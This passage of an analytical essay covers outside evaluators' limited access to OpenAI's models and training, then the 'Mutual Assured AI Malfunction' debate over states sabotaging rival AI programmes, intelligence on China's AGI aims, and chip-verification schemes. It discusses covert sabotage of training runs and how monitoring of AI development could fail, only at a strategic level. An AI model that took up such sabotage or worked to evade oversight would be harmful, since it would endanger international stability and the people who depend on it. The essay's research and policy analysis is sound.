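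- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using saved copies of the model and records from training.
- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

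This is far more than outsiders had in June, but less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo's evaluators speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement lists the same limits.

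The three dismissed researchers said the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. They have reason to criticize their former employer, but they worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised much more.

Some safeguards make the evaluators' reports more useful. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will then at least know where information is missing, which they could not learn if the company simply said nothing.

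The evaluators will still tell the public little about OpenAI's plans. None of them is assigned to report what the company intends to train next or when it will release it. thezvi notes that Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, and that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo's work on internal use could provide direct evidence of deployments that cannot be detected from outside the company, but the public will see that evidence only in a later report, after OpenAI has had a chance to ask for redactions.

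## States judging each other's AI programmes

OpenAI decided which evaluators to admit and how much to show them. A foreign government does not get this access, although it may have more at stake. Some strategists fear that the first country to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, would soon use it to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. That country might then be able to dominate the others. A government that shares this fear could attack a rival's AI programme on indirect evidence alone.

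In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the bid. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The sabotage might begin covertly, by spoiling a training run, and escalate to overt cyberattacks or missile strikes if that failed. If every state expects this response, none will dare to bid. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

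Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, which it can hardly overlook. Under MAIM, it threatens to act against a rival's AI project that is still under way, so it depends on strategic warning. Without that warning, the rival may win. A false warning may lead the state to start a conflict with a country that was not seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the loss from a rival's victory would be close to total, so the usual weighing of harms by their probability would justify sabotage even if the rival were unlikely to be seeking dominance.

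### Can a state see the bid in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he raises four objections.

He first argues that computing power, chips and data centres, which states can watch most easily, are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. New algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, as seemed to be the case with DeepSeek's R1. He imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when the chips are really for a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might then order sabotage, and China might retaliate.

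Like massed troops at a border, a Chinese stockpile of chips would be weak evidence of any particular plan, because China could easily have other reasons for it. For example, American export controls encourage every Chinese company to buy chips while it can.

Arnold's second objection is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use before its rival has a clear picture of what happened. A government with alarming but incomplete information would have to choose between waiting for more and attacking. Since each side would know that the other faced the same choice, both would have a reason to strike first. A delay like the month it took American aircraft to photograph the Soviet missiles in Cuba would matter little if the final stage of AI development took a year, but could be fatal if that stage took two weeks.

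His third objection is that the work is spread across many places. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe. This objection is weaker for the largest projects, since few companies can afford them. Arnold thinks monitoring is currently easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese companies release their models openly. If one side sees much less than the other, it will have to rely more on indirect evidence and may raise more false alarms.

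Finally, Arnold warns that spying can escalate the rivalry. A spy who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the work, and a government that catches one cannot be sure whether he came to observe or to steal. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to plant evidence that it is behind. Evidence that a rival is behind would therefore be least trustworthy when the rival was close to success.

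Arnold thinks MAIM could still work if states tracked more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and agreed on clear thresholds for action. The extra indicators would help with speed and dispersal only if they gave earlier or fuller information. They would do less to answer his first objection, because a country that wanted a national cloud service would also hire engineers and build power stations.

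### Red lines that nobody can monitor

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, raises a more basic problem with the thresholds. Deterrence needs a red line, an act that will trigger the threatened response. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The paper objects that this line comes very late, when little may separate ordinary automated programming from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

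A state could also approach the line too gradually for anyone to say when it had crossed. Each new model helps AI researchers a little more than the last, so there may be no single step that looks like the start of a recursion. Even a model's own developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be at a given task, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge the model's abilities with much less access to it.

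*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat deters only if the state making it can tell when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, which requires inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

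MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This resembles the old military rule of judging capabilities instead of intentions. Nobody would have to work out what a country wanted the chips for, because making or concentrating them would itself be the offence. MIRI's rule would also apply to the national cloud service in Arnold's example. MIRI accepts this because it wants to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all.

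### Where the two sides disagree

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

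They also argue that a red line can deter even if it is ambiguous. The United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. This is weak evidence, since a rival with no wish to attack the grid would also have left it alone. They expect states to clarify the lines by talking and, if that fails, through small acts of sabotage. Inspections would come later, because states will not accept them until they have a strong reason to.

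Both sides therefore think that states have poor intelligence on each other's AI programmes. They disagree mainly about what states would do if nobody adopted MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that frightened governments would sabotage each other anyway, so agreed steps and warnings could only make the sabotage less chaotic. If they are right, poor intelligence is not an objection to MAIM.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, instead expects AI to improve unevenly and in many small steps, with no moment at which one country suddenly gains total power. He reads the evidence as showing that neither Washington nor Beijing currently fears such a moment. If so, a doctrine of sabotage would introduce a new danger. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be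 "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping a rival's AI progress. Their apparent absence slightly favours Mazarr's view. But outsiders might not notice covert sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that superintelligence was not yet close enough to provoke such actions. The evidence so far cannot establish what governments would do if they thought superintelligence was that close.

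Hendrycks and Khoja are least convincing about what a rival's reaction would reveal. They write that if a state protects its AI projects against attack and refuses to negotiate, even after others have escalated, those others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state with no plan to dominate anyone would also protect its data centres after sabotage, so the reaction would have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The CIA made a similar mistake when it treated Iraq's explanation of the aluminium tubes as a cover story. RAND researchers recommend that the United States harden its own AI industry for purely defensive reasons. A Chinese analyst who followed Hendrycks and Khoja could take this hardening for preparation to seize control of the technology.

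### Is China pursuing AGI?

Before considering sabotage, a government has to decide whether its rival is trying to build AGI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, examined the evidence on China in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) interprets what is happening there in four ways and concludes that the truth is probably a messy and still-changing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

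This verdict is cautious and probably sensible, but it would be hard to prove wrong, since it fits both a Chinese drive for AGI in 2028 and the absence of one. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and that it run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. Officials would then have to set a standard of evidence before a crisis gave them a reason to lower it.

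Other analysts have been more definite. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Chan thinks they want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had described China as better organised than the United States to pursue AGI in its national ambition, adoption and infrastructure. Schmidt founded SCSP, so its assessment is not independent support for the fears behind MAIM.

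Soon after DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. In a dialogue that ChinaTalk published between a believer and a sceptic, the believer takes the meetings as a sign that the state now supports DeepSeek's ambitions. The sceptic replies that any government would have used such a success to restore confidence in the economy. The meetings would be likely under either explanation, so they are weak evidence of whether the state backs the pursuit of AGI.

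Xi Jinping's statements on AI are rare and hard to interpret. He gave a major speech at the World AI Conference in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at a Berlin research institute, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that he made his most substantial earlier remarks on AI in closed Politburo sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries. She reads the new speech as a vision of people learning to work with thinking machines. But Xi was addressing the whole world, and a leader with a secret AGI programme could have given the same speech. The gaps in the earlier summaries are no better evidence, because officials chose what to leave out.

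Analysts may also be watching for the wrong kind of project. According to American Affairs, some Chinese experts think larger language models will not lead to AGI, and put their hopes in "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one such programme in the city, which has attracted little attention abroad. An intelligence service that watched only for giant training runs could overlook it, much as Israel watched Egypt's airfields in 1973 while the Egyptian army prepared to cross the Suez Canal. The approach may also fail, so a Chinese programme with AGI as its stated aim is not necessarily close to achieving it.

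Chinese analysts may find it hard to judge whether the American government shares the leading American laboratories' goal of building AGI or superintelligence, or whether it would take control of a model that achieved it. The laboratories state this goal openly, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American technology companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, but these are the plans of private companies.

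Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. The country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If he is right, successful sabotage would prevent a smaller loss than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume, so a government would need much better evidence to justify it.

### A report that Beijing has decided

RAND has tested how Americans might respond if they knew more about China's intentions. In an exercise called Two Moonshots, players advised the president as members of an imaginary National Security Council. They first learned that American intelligence had reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government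 for direct support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

The players saw that the 12-month deadline depended on a technical claim about what was possible, and that they would have to judge whether it was true. They also had to judge the claims of the American company, which had reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. They argued about what was holding American developers back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

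The players had read the same intelligence report but recommended opposite policies, and their advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, too fast for the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to obstruct China's progress or speed up America's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

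The players in this exercise started with information that real analysts rarely get, a reliable report of the party's decision. Such a report would be direct evidence, but it left the players unsure whether the programme could succeed and how much success would matter. Rich Girven, writing on a RAND blog, describes the scenario slightly differently, with China announcing the programme. An announcement would be weaker evidence, because a government can announce a goal it does not expect to reach. The six runs of the game suggest that better intelligence about Beijing's decision would not by itself produce agreement in Washington, though they cannot show what officials would do in a real crisis.

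In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends less on such judgements. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These steps would be useful whether AGI arrived soon, late or never, so the government would not have to know how close China was to AGI.

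The only account of detection itself comes from an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can reliably tell when a competitor is approaching AGI, but also propose a national intelligence centre to monitor foreign AI development and spot dangerous military uses. These positions can be consistent, because armed forces usually have to test a weapon and train people to use it, which leaves signs that a model inside a data centre does not. The reviewer calls the two positions contradictory, a criticism that is stronger for cyberweapons, which may leave few such signs.

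Mazarr, who co-wrote the earlier critique of MAIM with Mueller and another colleague, also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI, but he suggests that it disperse and conceal parts of its own AI infrastructure so that a first strike couldn't destroy it. If China did the same, each country would be safer from attack but would know less about the other. This might reassure a government that mainly fears sabotage, but it might alarm one that is more worried about being overtaken.

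### Replacing inference with access

States could avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing to let each other check their AI programmes. Under a typical verification proposal, each state would declare its AI chips and data centres, and inspectors would compare the declaration with what they found. States would then have to judge whether a rival is keeping to the agreement, which is usually easier than judging what it intends.

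Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the one by Baker and colleagues. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity. They sort the proposed measures by three tasks: making sure declared sites follow the rules, preventing new chips from going anywhere else, and finding undeclared chips. The table shows how many of the eight proposals include some of the main measures.

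| Measure | What it would help to establish | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | What the chips at a declared site are doing | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | How many chips a state has, and where | 7 |
| Challenge inspections, which one party can demand | Whether a particular suspicion is correct | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | Whether new chips reach declared sites | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | Whether there are large undeclared sites | 6 |
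| Protection for whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | 5 |
| Interviews and other human sources | What staff know about sites and projects | 4 |
| Repeating declared computations | Whether a training run was what its owner said | 3 |

These totals measure how popular the ideas are among people who write such proposals, not whether they work. Two of the eight proposals share a lead author, so the totals don't reflect eight independent opinions.

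Chip tracking is practical because few companies can make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and compare the total with the register. If factories had delivered a million chips to a country and its register listed 950,000, the country would have to account for the other 50,000, some of which might be broken or in transit. The system would also have to cover Chinese factories, since Huawei already fills data centres with chips of its own design.

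A register measures capability, and inspectors can see how a state is using its chips today. To learn what its leaders have decided to do next, inspectors would need human sources. Interviews with engineers who had worked on a project or attended the meeting that approved it could provide direct evidence. Whistleblower protection is meant to encourage such people to come forward, but it depends on the state keeping its promise, and an engineer in a secret government project may expect prison whatever the agreement says. If nobody came forward, this would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

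An agreement would also make a refusal more informative. At present, China's refusal to show Americans around a data centre would mean almost nothing, because no country is obliged to admit its rivals. Suppose both countries had agreed to challenge inspections, and that a state would refuse one 60 per cent of the time if it were cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio would be 6, so a refusal would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. A refusal would still not prove cheating, as the case of Iraq showed.

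Koopmanschap and Barten think states already have the technical means to track new chips and to control declared sites, by shutting them down if necessary. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if dangerous models come to need less computing. Dispersed hardware weakens any indicator that depends on finding and measuring buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. An agreement would have to begin with a search for many of the rest. If production tracking then worked, states would not need to repeat that search for each new generation of chips.

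Their comparison covers only what is technically possible, not whether governments would let foreign inspectors into buildings that also hold military work or whether companies would trust them with trade secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to overcome that reluctance. Mazarr argues that states should first promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, then take further measures to build confidence.

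CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Either government could use the channel to ask about a data centre that worried it, but without inspections it would have to rely on the other's answer.
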